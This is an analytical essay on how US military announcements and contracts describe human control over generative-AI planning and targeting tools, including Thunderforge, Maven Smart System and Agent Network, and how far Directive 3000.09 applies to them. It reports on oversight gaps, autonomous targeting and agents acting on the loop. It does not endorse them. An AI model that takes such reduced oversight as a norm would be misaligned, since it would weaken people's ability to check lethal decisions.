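# "Human in the loop" claims in US military generative AI announcements: what they say and how to check them

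## What "human in the loop" means and which US programs it describes

"Human in the loop" commonly means that a system cannot take a given action until a person acts or approves. Since March 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the current administration calls the Department of War) has announced several programs that use generative AI, software that writes text on request, in military planning, intelligence and targeting. The announcements usually say that people stay in charge, but the wording varies, and official texts use "human in the loop" to mean different things. They tend not to specify who may decide what, how closely anyone reviews the software's output, how often reviewers reject it, or what records are kept. Omitting a safeguard from a public text is not evidence that the program lacks it.

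Suppose an AI agent reads several hundred reports overnight and drafts three options for moving supplies past a threatened road. The commander picks one, and her staff carries it out. A human is in the loop for the choice of route, in the common sense that nothing moves until she chooses. But no human is in the loop when the agent sifts the reports, and if it drops a better option, she can't tell from her screen.

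If a duty officer had watched the agent work and could have stopped it, that officer would have been *on* the loop, meaning the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. When nobody can intervene, people are *out of* the loop. An AI agent here is software built on a language model that carries out a series of steps, such as searching databases and drafting options, without a new instruction for each. The commander's agent provided decision support, meaning it informed or recommended and left the formal decision to a person. These terms apply to a particular action, and one system can have a person in the loop for one step and no one involved in the next. An assurance that doesn't name the action is therefore hard to test.

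### From labelled images to written options

AI that helps the US military find targets is older than today's language models. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces, and much of that work has been computer vision, which finds and labels objects in imagery. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a possible target in live drone or satellite video appears inside a yellow box on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the label. If the label is "truck", an analyst can check it by looking at the same image. Analysts can still get it wrong, and they may never look at an object that the model failed to box.

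Language models add summaries, rankings and options in prose. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can process thousands of computer-vision detections and identify patterns across time. He said they can also help analysts interpret an adversary's intent and develop possible courses of action. Much of the appeal is that an officer can read such a product in a minute, but tracing its claims to their sources takes longer. A sentence about an enemy commander's intent may rest on forty reports, two or none, because language models sometimes write fluent statements that no source supports. Developers can attach a link to each source report, which helps officers check what the model wrote but does little to reveal what it left out.

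How much this matters for human judgment is disputed, and there is little public evidence on either side. CSIS says Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but the figures it offers measure speed and staffing, not quality of judgment. In an exercise series in 2023 and 2024, for instance, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell with more than two thousand staff. An anonymous official in Manson's book credits language models with a further fivefold gain in targeting speed, but that figure doesn't measure judgment either.

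Annett and Giordano (2026) are more worried. In *Losing the Loop*, a National Defense University essay, they argue that as software takes over the ranking, filtering and framing of information, the person at the end can turn from a decision-maker into a supervisor. That person still has the authority to decide, but the pace of operations leaves less time to think, and the ranking has already narrowed the choice. Annett and Giordano call the effects on thinking measurable but report no measurements. The mechanism is still plausible, and it fits the example of the commander with her three options fairly well.

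### The programs

The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to the KJZZ public-radio story *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A few names recur when officials discuss generative AI and human control.

The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced the planning program Thunderforge in March 2025, with Scale AI as lead contractor. The program is meant to use language models and AI agents to draft and compare courses of action for the staffs that plan large operations.

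Maven Smart System is a platform that grew out of Project Maven, and Palantir is its main software contractor. It puts sensor feeds and other intelligence on one map. A user can select a detected target, compare the available aircraft or weapons, order a strike and watch the result without leaving the program. CSIS reports that US forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. CSIS also reports that a March 2026 memo set it on course to become a program of record, a status that provides a lasting place in the Pentagon's budget.

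Agent Network, which the Pentagon launched in June 2026, is the newest of these programs. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 described it as a project to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to carrying out strikes. A single phrase about human control in the program therefore covers both paperwork and the use of lethal force.

### Directive 3000.09

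People often cite DoD Directive 3000.09 to argue that US policy already guarantees human control. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with the current public text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central standard requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the text never uses the phrase "human in the loop".

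The directive classifies weapons by what the operator does. A weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone switches it on, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from a person. Weapons that a supervisor can override also fall under this definition, so a weapon with a human on the loop is autonomous in the directive's terms. A semi-autonomous system engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

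Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff conduct the first review. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. At the first review, the officials verify, among other things, that the design allows for appropriate human judgment, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intends or else stop or request operator input, and that a preliminary legal review is complete. At the second, they verify that testers have shown the training, doctrine and interfaces to work, that a full legal review is complete, and that monitoring is in place to catch changes that could cause failures.

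Semi-autonomous weapon systems do not need this senior review. Neither do some defensive systems that an operator supervises, such as those that intercept attacks on a base or ship, provided that they fire at objects and not at people. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects are also exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

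The directive does not require a human in the loop for every engagement, although people still believe it does. In February 2021 an Army colonel responsible for counter-drone requirements said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from 2022, calls him "simply wrong". In 2026 Annett and Giordano made much the same claim as the colonel, writing that the directive mandates human involvement in all operational engagements of AI-based systems. They may mean involvement loosely, since they count the people who design a system and those who authorize its use, but in that sense a fully autonomous weapon has a human involved too. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official in charge of policy on emerging capabilities, said in a 2023 briefing reported by Breaking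 Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

Critics have mostly objected to the word "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) says the revised directive missed a chance to clear up ambiguity in the 2012 version, and the Arms Control Association notes that the new text again leaves "appropriate levels of human judgment" without clarification. Some flexibility is arguably useful, because a gun defending a ship against missiles must fire within seconds, while a staff planning a raid may have days, and no single amount of judgment suits both. But the wording makes compliance hard for outsiders to check. A checkable claim is precise enough that someone with stated access could find it false, and "appropriate" sets no standard to test against. Outsiders also have little access. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about the reviews, a Pentagon spokesperson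 declined to comment on the process for any particular weapon system.

### How far the directive reaches software that recommends

The 2023 directive covers weapon systems. Its list of exclusions ends with "Autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". That item is not in the list in the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), as amended in 2017. The addition may only spell out what the title already implied, and Horowitz described the 2023 changes as minor clarifications. Either way, Directive 3000.09 does not apply to pure planning software, such as an agent that drafts a campaign plan or a supply route, however many steps the agent takes by itself.

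Targeting software is harder to classify. Under the 2023 Department of Defense directive, a semi-autonomous weapon system may use autonomy to identify potential targets, alert operators to them and prioritize selected targets, as long as an operator keeps control over the selection. The directive's rules on testing, training and readable interfaces apply to a program like Maven Smart System only if the Pentagon treats it as part of a weapon system rather than as a separate information system. The directive's glossary refers readers to the department's dictionary of military terms for the definition of "weapon system". Under either classification, software can nominate objects or people as possible targets without passing the three-official review, as long as a person makes the selection. The strike itself must still comply with other rules, including the law of war and the Pentagon's recently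 revised targeting doctrine.

Much then depends on what counts as a person selecting a target. The directive defines target selection as identifying an individual target or a specific group "for engagement". If the software ranks forty candidates and an officer accepts the top one after a few seconds, the officer has formally selected it. It is much less clear whether the officer has identified it, and the directive sets no minimum time, information or expertise that would settle the question.

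CSIS's 2026 paper *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing which systems are treated as autonomous weapons. It argues that the directive's definition concerns what a system does, but people still read it as a rule about drones and munitions. Under the paper's reading, software that picks targets and directs weapons at them without further human input should count as an autonomous weapon system, even if it isn't part of a drone or munition. The argument is sound within its scope, but it would still leave out the commander's overnight agent, which makes recommendations and never engages targets. At one point the paper also proposes covering any agent whose actions can lead to a kill, and that broader wording might well include software that only nominates targets. The two versions would produce very different rules for Maven Smart System.

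The Pentagon has softer guidance for software outside the directive. A 2021 memo sets out six tenets of "responsible AI", including oversight and real-time monitoring. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, published a review of ten AI projects, including tools for processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions. KJZZ reports that four of the ten officials the GAO surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Ten projects are too few to represent the total of more than 300, and some of the ten were at an early stage. Still, the three officials' uncertainty is a poor sign for tools whose safety depends on monitoring.

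### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump issued a memorandum on AI in national security, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It orders the secretary to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and to review it every year after that. The update must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". Nguyen and Horowitz, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, observe that the memorandum places accountability for AI use within the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

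The memorandum calls for AI systems to have controllability, among other qualities, and defines it as the ability to "monitor the operation and outcomes of a system and take corrective action". This is close to a description of a human on the loop. The memorandum does not call for a human in the loop, and it mentions human oversight only once, in a complaint that foreign competitors have too little regard for it. It leaves room for a revised directive based on this definition to keep the 2023 standard of human judgment or to rely more on supervision.

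The 90 days ended on about 3 September 2026, but web and news searches up to 4 December found no published update. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published on 2 December, covers the new headquarters that the Pentagon is building for drones and robotic weapons. It mentions no reissued directive, though an article about deadlines and appointments might not mention one even if it existed. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued an update without publishing it.

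NSPM-11 also ordered a separate policy, with the same 90-day deadline, for governing AI in national security systems generally. That policy could matter more than the rewritten directive for planning tools like Thunderforge, because it applies whether or not the software counts as a weapon. For weapons, the January 2023 text is the latest public version of the directive available for checking officials' claims. The Pentagon cleared it for public release and posts such documents on its Directives Division website, which is the place to look for a successor.

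## Comparing the wording of press releases and officials' statements

Most public assurances about human control of military AI are at most one sentence long. A reader can still test one by asking who is speaking, which person the speaker means, what that person does, and which decisions the assurance covers.

The speaker matters because people can only promise what they control. A software company can describe how it built a tool, but the headquarters that uses the tool decides who must approve what, so the company's promise of human control depends partly on what the headquarters does. A named official who testifies to Congress also has more to lose from a false statement than one who answers a reporter anonymously. The "human" in the claim could be a general or a help-desk contractor. The verb matters even more, because someone who must approve an action can block it by doing nothing,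 while someone who supervises has to notice a problem and step in. A promise about "final decisions" covers fewer steps than a promise about every decision.

Of two invented assurances, "The targeting officer accepts or rejects each target nomination before the commander sees it" is easier to check than "Humans oversee the system at all times". (A target nomination proposes an object or person as a possible target, before anyone approves a strike.) The first assurance gives a named role a decision right, meaning the authority to approve or refuse a particular action, and an inspector with access to the operations center could find it false in an afternoon. The second sounds stronger because it allows no exceptions, but it is hard to say what the inspector would have to see to disprove it.

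### Planning software

The assurance that reporters repeated about Thunderforge came from its lead contractor, Scale AI. In *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), a blog post published the day the contract was announced, the company wrote that its agents for military planners would work "always under human oversight". The phrase appears in parentheses in a sentence about Scale's partners and doesn't identify the overseer, who could be a planner at Indo-Pacific Command, a Scale engineer or a test official in Washington. "Oversight" also covers both a planner approving each step of a draft and a colonel reading a monthly summary of the software's performance. In the same post, Scale urges the US to adopt military AI "under careful human supervision", but that is advice to the country and doesn't describe the product.

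The government seems to have promised less in its own announcement, which the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) published the same day. Long passages of it appear in news coverage, including a MeriTalk story by Lisbeth Perez and DevX's *Defense Innovation Unit launches Thunderforge AI project*. They include statements from Bryce Goodman, who leads the program, from the commander of Indo-Pacific Command and from European Command's chief of staff. The passages are about speed, data and modernization, and none mentions oversight, approval or review. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, which drew on both announcements, attributes the oversight line to Scale.

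DIU has come closer on other occasions. Its earlier solicitation asked for faster planning "while maintaining rigor and human judgment", according to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* (2025). *Pentagon taps AI for military planning with Thunderforge project* quotes a DIU spokesperson telling The Register that "maintaining human oversight is critical", but the quote doesn't specify who performs that oversight. The same article also reports DIU's more useful claim that Thunderforge's design lets users trace how the AI reached a result and see how confident it was. An auditor could ask to see that feature working.

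The Maritime Executive's *Indo-Pacific Command Gets AI Tools for Wargaming and Operational Planning* describes "the developers" as emphasizing that the agents will always operate under human oversight. That statement came from Scale, but a reader would take "the developers" to include Microsoft and Anduril, which supply language models and modeling software.

The wording also turned out to allow less human involvement than it suggests. Indo-Pacific Command tried parts of Thunderforge in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, and Dan Tadross, Scale's head of public sector, later explained the design in IEEE Spectrum's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. He said Scale wanted to shift the operator from being "in the loop", which he equated with micromanaging a single process, to being "on the loop" and applying "strategic judgment to the options generated". His labels don't match common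 usage very well. An operator who chooses among finished options is in the loop for that choice, and at most on the loop for the analysis that produced them. Still, Tadross is more informative than the blog post because he explains where in the process the operator acts.

In the same article, Goodman gave a reason the analysis matters: a language model might present a convincing plan that, on closer inspection, sends a warship through Australia. A planner would probably catch that error on a map. A plan that relies on a port too shallow for its ships could be just as convincing, and catching that error requires someone who knows the port.

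*Agentic Warfare*, a later policy paper from Scale AI, lists "agentic planning tools embedded in combatant commands" among the systems that need human oversight. The description fits Thunderforge, though the paper doesn't name it. Scale writes that the human's exact role in each system, including when people must exercise judgment and what they are accountable for, "remains to be fully defined". It recommends keeping people "on or in the loop" permanently but doesn't choose between the two.

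The paper covers military AI as a whole and mostly argues for training the workforce, so it would be unfair to read it as a confession about Thunderforge. But it fits poorly with Scale's earlier wording. In 2025 Scale promised constant oversight of its agents, and it later wrote that someone still had to work out what the overseers of such agents do. Both statements can be true if the oversight exists but nobody has settled what it involves. In that case, a legislator can learn very little from the phrase "always under human oversight".

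The Army's assurance about COA-GPT, an experimental tool that generates and compares courses of action, addresses a different worry, the loss of jobs. Amar Marathe, who manages the program, says in the Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) that "We are not replacing Soldiers with AI". But a staff could keep all its planners and still pass AI drafts along unread. The article explains how leaders steer the software, for instance by drawing on a shared map, but it doesn't describe anyone approving or rejecting a draft. This omission is easy to excuse because the Army was still trying the tool out with soldiers at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026, and the laboratory lists how generative AI changes the responsibilities of planning staffs among the questions it has yet to study.

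### Three scopes on 25 June 2026

When the Pentagon launched Agent Network on 25 June 2026, its officials described human control over AI in three ways within a day. Two are in the Department of War's release, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. In it, the Pentagon wrote that commanders "remain in charge of every decision", and Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, said the program keeps "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision".

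The third description comes from an unnamed Pentagon official, who told Bloomberg News that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Bloomberg was reporting on the military's revised targeting doctrine, and NDTV republished the story. The phrase "human in the loop" doesn't appear in the Agent Network release.

Suppose an AI agent reads the night's intelligence reports and finds signs of a missile launcher under some trees. It discards forty other reports as irrelevant, puts the launcher third on a list of possible targets, suggests an aircraft to strike it, and recommends moving a fuel convoy out of the launcher's range. The commander approves the strike, and an aide accepts the convoy's new route.

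"Every decision" probably means every decision that reaches a commander, which makes the claim close to true by definition. Taken literally, the phrase would cover all of this, including the forty discarded reports. The Pentagon can hardly mean that, because the release also describes agents that scan intelligence systems continuously and turn their findings into options "within seconds", and no commander could make each sorting decision at that rate. "In charge" makes the promise even easier to keep. A commander is in charge of everything her unit does, including what a sergeant does without asking her, so by that standard she is in charge of the agent's list even if she never sees it. The wording does commit the commander to answering for mistakes, but it doesn't commit anyone to looking at the list.

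Stanley's phrase "every targeting decision" leaves out the convoy. How much of targeting it covers depends on where decisions begin. If putting the launcher third on the list is a targeting decision, Stanley promised human judgment at a step that the agent performs. He promised much less if only approving the strike counts. He also did not say that a person makes each decision. Human judgment might be "at the center" because an officer weighed the evidence for the launcher, or because officers wrote the rules the software uses to rank launchers.

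The official's "critical operational decisions" could include the convoy again, because operations cover movement and supply as well as strikes. But the convoy's route would have to be critical, and the official didn't explain who judges that, or when. Approving the strike surely counts as critical, but ranking the launcher might not. The official's verb sets the strictest requirement of the three, at least if the official meant "in the loop" in its common sense.

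So the statement with the broadest scope used the weakest verb, while the one with the most demanding verb also included a qualifier. A journalist who combined "every decision" with "always in the loop" would report a promise that nobody at the Pentagon made that day. There is no sign that anyone planned the differences. All three statements can be true at once, and they may come from different people writing for different purposes.

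The Pentagon wrote in the release that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The official reused this sentence in the reply to Bloomberg but replaced "Agent Network" with "Department AI technologies", leaving a stray "it" from the original. This edit matters because the claim now covers all of the Pentagon's AI instead of one program, which makes it harder to defend. Directive 3000.09 allows for weapons that select and strike targets by themselves. Whether the wider claim is false depends on which such weapons the military has fielded and whether their software counts as AI, and the official addressed neither point. The claim is also only about the present, while the doctrine Bloomberg had asked about covers future systems in which AI initiates actions.

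Perez's MeriTalk article on the launch gave a fourth version. She wrote of "human-supervised AI agents" and of "keeping humans in supervisory roles", and neither phrase is in the release. She credits Pentagon officials with other details that the release lacks, such as an early focus on "predictive targeting", so she may have had a briefing or a second document. Her wording arguably describes weaker human control than the Pentagon's, though it sounds more reassuring, because a supervisor is a person on the loop and the Pentagon had put commanders in charge of every decision.

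Six weeks before the launch, Stanley had given Congress a weaker assurance than he later gave the press. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told a House subcommittee that Maven's engineers had set out to build tools that "amplify human judgment". He also mentioned Agent Network as a project that Indo-Pacific Command helps lead. He did not say in the statement who makes final targeting decisions. Members could have asked him at the hearing, and officials use such statements mainly to argue for resources. Even so, one would expect him to give the firmer assurance to Congress, which oversees the program.

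### Statements during the war with Iran

Officials made their plainest statements about lethal force during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. On 11 March, Adm. Brad Cooper, who oversaw the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in a video that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot and what not to shoot" and on when to shoot. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) notes that he didn't identify the AI systems his command was using.

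Cooper's sentence is better than most because he commanded the forces in question and lists the decisions. But "final" covers only the last step before a strike, not the earlier ones, where software or staff narrow down the candidates. That makes "what not to shoot" harder to interpret than it looks. An officer who rejects a proposed target has decided not to shoot, but nobody makes that decision about a target the software never proposes. The opposite error, in which the software proposes something that should never have been on the list, is worse because the final decision is the only check left.

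Five weeks later, at a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, Cooper said that "Humans are always in the loop in this process", according to New Kerala's *US highlights AI use in Iran operations* (2026). He had been talking about teams that used AI to sift information and speed up decisions, so "this process" might mean the sifting, the decisions or both. The March sentence is therefore the better one to quote when holding Cooper to his word.

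Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee that spring, "We follow the law and humans make decisions," and added that "AI is not making lethal decisions". The first statement doesn't specify which decisions humans make, but read with the second, it probably means decisions to kill. Lyngaas explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, a CNN report on the testimony, that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but places no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the steps that lead to a strike. The military could therefore keep Hegseth's promise and still use software for much of the work that shapes each decision.

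A Pentagon official also said in a statement to CNN that the department maintains in the 2023 directive on autonomous weapons that "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive contains no such statement, and it allows for weapons with no human in the loop. The official may have meant that people always activate these weapons and answer for their use. The rest of the statement supports that reading, since it places responsibility on the operator and the chain of command. Under that reading, though, a person could be responsible for an action they had no chance to stop.

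Adm. Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, has described a different kind of control. He told a conference in Tampa that troops "have to be very careful" about how they bring AI into the use of lethal force, Telegraph India reports. He said he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit, but people would need confidence that it would deliver violence "only where we intend it to be delivered". People would then exercise much of their control beforehand, by testing the weapon and setting its limits, and might not approve each strike. Directive 3000.09 takes roughly this approach to autonomous weapons. Bradley was speaking of the future, so his remarks don't contradict Hegseth's about the present, but they show that a senior commander can be cautious about AI without promising a human in the loop.

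When reporters asked the Pentagon about Bradley's remarks, an anonymous official described "functional battlefield tools" that help troops identify targets more quickly. The answer, as reported, includes no promise about who decides. Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at Bradley's command, made a general promise, saying that AI is "not to replace operator judgment, it's to enhance it". Like the Army's line about replacing soldiers, her statement describes a purpose, so an inspector would struggle to show that it was false.

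### Intelligence work

Officials have been more open about taking people out of intelligence work, perhaps because moving or summarizing a report doesn't by itself kill anyone. Lt. Gen. Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators on 12 May 2026 about a tool a small team had built to protect aircraft from Iranian threats. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript (2026), the team used AI to "put humans on the loop instead of in the process the whole time". People had needed 20 to 30 minutes to get top secret intelligence to a crew, but with the tool, bots downgraded it to secret and put it in the cockpit two to three seconds after a detection.

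Commanders rarely say as openly as Conley did that people no longer carry out a step. He presented the change as an achievement, and it may well be one. He told the senators that his command has data indicating the tool saved a lot of aircraft, though he gave no figures.

Lowering an item's classification is risky because a careless version can reveal how the US learned something. Nobody can weigh that risk for each item in two or three seconds. Most likely, someone with authority approved rules in advance. For example, the rules might let the bots pass on a threat's type and location but require them to remove everything about the source. Conley didn't describe any such rules or explain who could stop a bad message before a crew acted on it. He also spoke only of "AI bots", so the tool may not use a language model.

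His account is hard to reconcile with the official's assurance in June that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", because warning a crew about a threat in hostile airspace seems fairly critical. Both statements could be true if the decision is the crew's choice to turn away, not the passing on of the warning, which is a reasonable view. Or the June official may have counted people on the loop as being in it. Lt. Gen. Ferguson, who testified beside Conley for the Army's special operations forces, grouped the two together when he described AI that would screen out surveillance material to reduce the work of "the human that is on or in the loop".

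News reports also relayed Conley's testimony imprecisely. Air Force Times' *AI tool has saved a lot of aircraft in Epic Fury* (2026) quotes his remark about the loop, but then reports that "nine crew members" used the bots to convert the data. The transcript doesn't mention nine people. It describes "an MQ-9 crew", the crew of a Reaper drone, as the recipient, so the reporter seems to have misheard. The article therefore adds nine people to a step that Conley said bots had automated. Telegraph India's one-sentence summary mentions the bots but omits his remark about the loop.

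Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), said in June 2025 that the agency, which analyzes satellite imagery and maps, labels products made entirely by AI as "machine-generated GEOINT", short for geospatial intelligence. He explains in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* that the label includes a matrix showing whether a machine analyzed the image or distributed the product. Commanders, the secretary of defense and the president can then ask further questions.

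Whitworth's label identifies the step that a machine performed, so a commander knows that no analyst has vouched for that part and can ask for one who will. This disclosure is clearer than most of the assurances that a human is involved. The agency told Breaking Defense that it couldn't release an image of the label or its full text, so outsiders can't judge how clear it is in practice. Whitworth was less definite about when people must get involved again. For targeting, warning and safe navigation, he said, a model "may" need to accept "that a human needs to double check".

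*Generative AI is learning to spy for the US military* (O'Donnell, 2025), published in MIT Technology Review, describes the 15th Marine Expeditionary Unit's trial of generative AI during a Pacific deployment for much of 2024. One officer told DefenseScoop that the unit used it to summarize situation reports. Another used it to translate and summarize local news to gauge feeling about the US military presence. Inside Telecom quotes Capt. Will Lowdon, who used it to help draft daily intelligence reports, as saying, "We still need to validate the sources."

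Lowdon's remark is modest and nearly checkable. He used the tool himself, "we" evidently means the people he worked with, and the task is specific. But he doesn't say how much validating they did. His words would fit opening every source or only two, and "need to" describes a duty that a tired officer can skip.

### Ten statements compared

The table breaks down ten of these statements. The last column lists the safeguards missing from each statement, though the program may still have them.

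| Who speaks | Which person | What the person does | Which decisions | What is unstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI, on Thunderforge | Nobody named | "Oversight" | All work by its planning agents | Whether oversight means approving, watching or auditing |
| Marathe, in the Army Research Laboratory article on COA-GPT | "Soldiers" | Keep their place | None named | Who accepts or rejects a draft plan |
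| The Department of War, on Agent Network | "Commanders" | "Remain in charge" | "Every decision" | Whether sorting and ranking by agents count as decisions |
| Stanley, in the same release | Nobody named | Exercises "judgment" | "Every targeting decision" | Whose judgment, and whether nominations count |
| Unnamed official, in Bloomberg's story on NDTV | "A human" | Is "always in the loop" | "Critical operational decisions" | What is critical, and who says so |
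| Cooper, in DefenseScoop | "Humans" | "Make final decisions" | What to shoot, what not to shoot, and when | Who narrows the list beforehand |
| Hegseth, as Lyngaas reports | "Humans" | "Make decisions" | "Lethal decisions", from his next sentence | Whether choosing candidates is part of a lethal decision |
| Conley, to the Senate Armed Services Committee | "Humans" | Are "on the loop" | Downgrading intelligence and sending it to crews | Who set the rules, and who can stop an error in time |
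| Whitworth, in Breaking Defense | Nobody | Nothing | The steps marked on NGA's label | How many products carry the label |
| Lowdon, in Inside Telecom | "We", evidently his colleagues | "Validate the sources" | What goes into daily intelligence reports | How many sources they check, and how |

### How much brevity excuses

Nobody should expect a press release to fill in the whole last column. Its writer has about a page to describe a program whose users and software may change within months, so a short sentence that stays true can be better than a detailed one that soon becomes wrong. Some details should also stay secret. An enemy who knew which strikes need a colonel's approval, and how long approval takes, could time his movements accordingly.

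The military can be careful about safeguards even when its statements don't mention them. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says in the Telegraph India article that the public often underestimates how cautiously the US military treats new technology. She says commanders want their missions to succeed, which includes avoiding friendly fire, civilian casualties and misidentified targets.

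These defenses justify some omissions better than others. Approval times and thresholds may well be sensitive, but the kind of decision a promise covers and the verb it uses usually aren't, as officials have shown by discussing both. Cooper listed three decisions in one sentence during a war. Conley told an open hearing which step people had left. Whitworth described the categories on NGA's label while his agency withheld the label itself, which seems about the right limit on disclosure. If the Pentagon meant strike decisions, it could have written "every decision to strike" in the Agent Network release, adding two words without giving an adversary anything to use.

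Secrecy also explains only what the Pentagon keeps from the public, because Congress can receive classified details. Yet in March 2026, top members of the House Armed Services Committee said they had no clear picture of how the military was using AI against Iran, according to NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used*. The Pentagon may not be the only one at fault, since the committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, told NOTUS that he already had enough to do and was "not looking for detail like that".

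## Reading contract notices and supplier agreements

Contract documents are usually better evidence than press releases, because a party that breaks a contract can lose money. But a software contract mostly covers what the supplier must deliver. Rules about which officer approves a strike are usually in orders and operating procedures, so a contract may omit them even when the program has strict ones. A reader can still check whether the contract requires the supplier to build tools for reviewing, refusing and recording the software's output, and whether it limits how the military may use the software.

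### What each document discloses

| Document | Where to look | What it usually discloses | What it usually omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | SAM.gov, the federal contracting site, or the buying office's own site | The problem, the features the buyer wants, and who may bid | Whether anyone must use those features |
| Award notice | The Pentagon's contract announcements and press releases | The winner, and often the price, place of work and end date | Most technical requirements |
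| Prototype agreement | Rarely online, so a reader normally has to request it | Deliverables, milestones, payments and data rights | Passages the government withholds as secret or commercially sensitive |
| Supplier's terms | The supplier's website | Uses that the supplier allows or forbids | Terms it negotiated privately with one customer |

Thunderforge, like many military AI projects, started as a prototype. The Pentagon makes prototype agreements under its "other transaction" authority, which exempts it from most of the usual contracting rules. The conditions mainly concern who takes part and who pays. According to a Defense Innovation Unit solicitation, a "nontraditional" contractor (broadly, one that hasn't recently worked under the Pentagon's full cost-accounting rules) must contribute significantly, or every participant must be a small business or nontraditional contractor, or non-federal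 sources must pay at least a third of the cost. None of these conditions concerns how people will use the product. These agreements are attractive because they are fast. The unit often makes awards within 60 to 90 days, according to its *Open Solicitations* page.

The text of these agreements often isn't public, for fairly ordinary reasons. The government doesn't routinely publish the full text of standard contracts either. Companies put trade secrets in their proposals, and federal law lets the Pentagon withhold proposals and confidential technical information for five years, even when someone files a freedom-of-information request. Work on classified networks adds material that only people with security clearances can read. A congressional committee or an inspector general can and should ask for the agreement itself, because the public documents rarely make clear what it requires.

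### What the Thunderforge solicitation asked for

DIU invited proposals for Thunderforge on 23 August 2024. The project's aim, quoted in MeriTalk's *DIU Seeking Generative AI Tools for Thunderforge Effort*, was to "augment human planners and command staff" by processing information, drafting plans and helping to generate options. According to DefenseScoop's *DIU wants to buy generative AI tech for Thunderforge initiative*, DIU also wanted automated wargames of each course of action against likely enemy moves, and comparisons of the advantages and risks.

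The most useful requirement for human control is that staff must be able to review, modify, refine and compare the AI's products easily. A tester could check this, since a tool that produced locked files would fail. But the requirement applies only to the software, so staff could still pass drafts along unread. The requirements that DefenseScoop reports don't make any named role responsible for approving a draft or include an audit or a log of changes. The full solicitation and the agreement that followed may go further.

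Breaking Defense noted that the announcements of the March 2025 award gave few details and no funding amount. It expected staff officers to review the drafts, but based this on recent military experiments rather than a contract term.

DIU told bidders that the prototype might lead to a production contract, which could matter more because it would be open to other parts of the Pentagon and might be "significantly larger". If the prototype agreement has no rule on human review, the production contract would be a natural place to add one, and a legislator who wants such a rule should ask for it before the Pentagon signs that contract.

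The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) sometimes specifies the human role. In a 2026 solicitation for software to manage radio frequencies, initially for armored brigades, it asked for AI that sorts the work "without persistent human-in-the-loop bottlenecking" while providing "human-on-the-loop functionality". This wording makes it unusually clear that the software doesn't wait for human approval. A solicitation for planning or targeting software could be just as clear about which steps require a person's approval.

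Readers can check notices for Maven Smart System and Agent Network in the same way, to see whether they require approval by a named role, an audit or a log, or only capabilities such as faster detection of targets. Searching by program name may miss some notices, because a notice can list the work under the contractor or the command that pays for it. Maven is expected to become a program of record, which should also produce budget documents, and these tend to describe a system in more detail than award notices do. For Agent Network, the Pentagon has already announced one term that any contract for its AI services should contain.

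### "Any lawful use"

That term comes from the same January 2026 AI strategy that described Agent Network. In it, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision in every Pentagon contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An April court order, reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), also quotes his instruction to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". The Pentagon's agreements of 1 May 2026 with eight companies, which cover AI on classified networks, similarly give "lawful operational use" as their stated limit.

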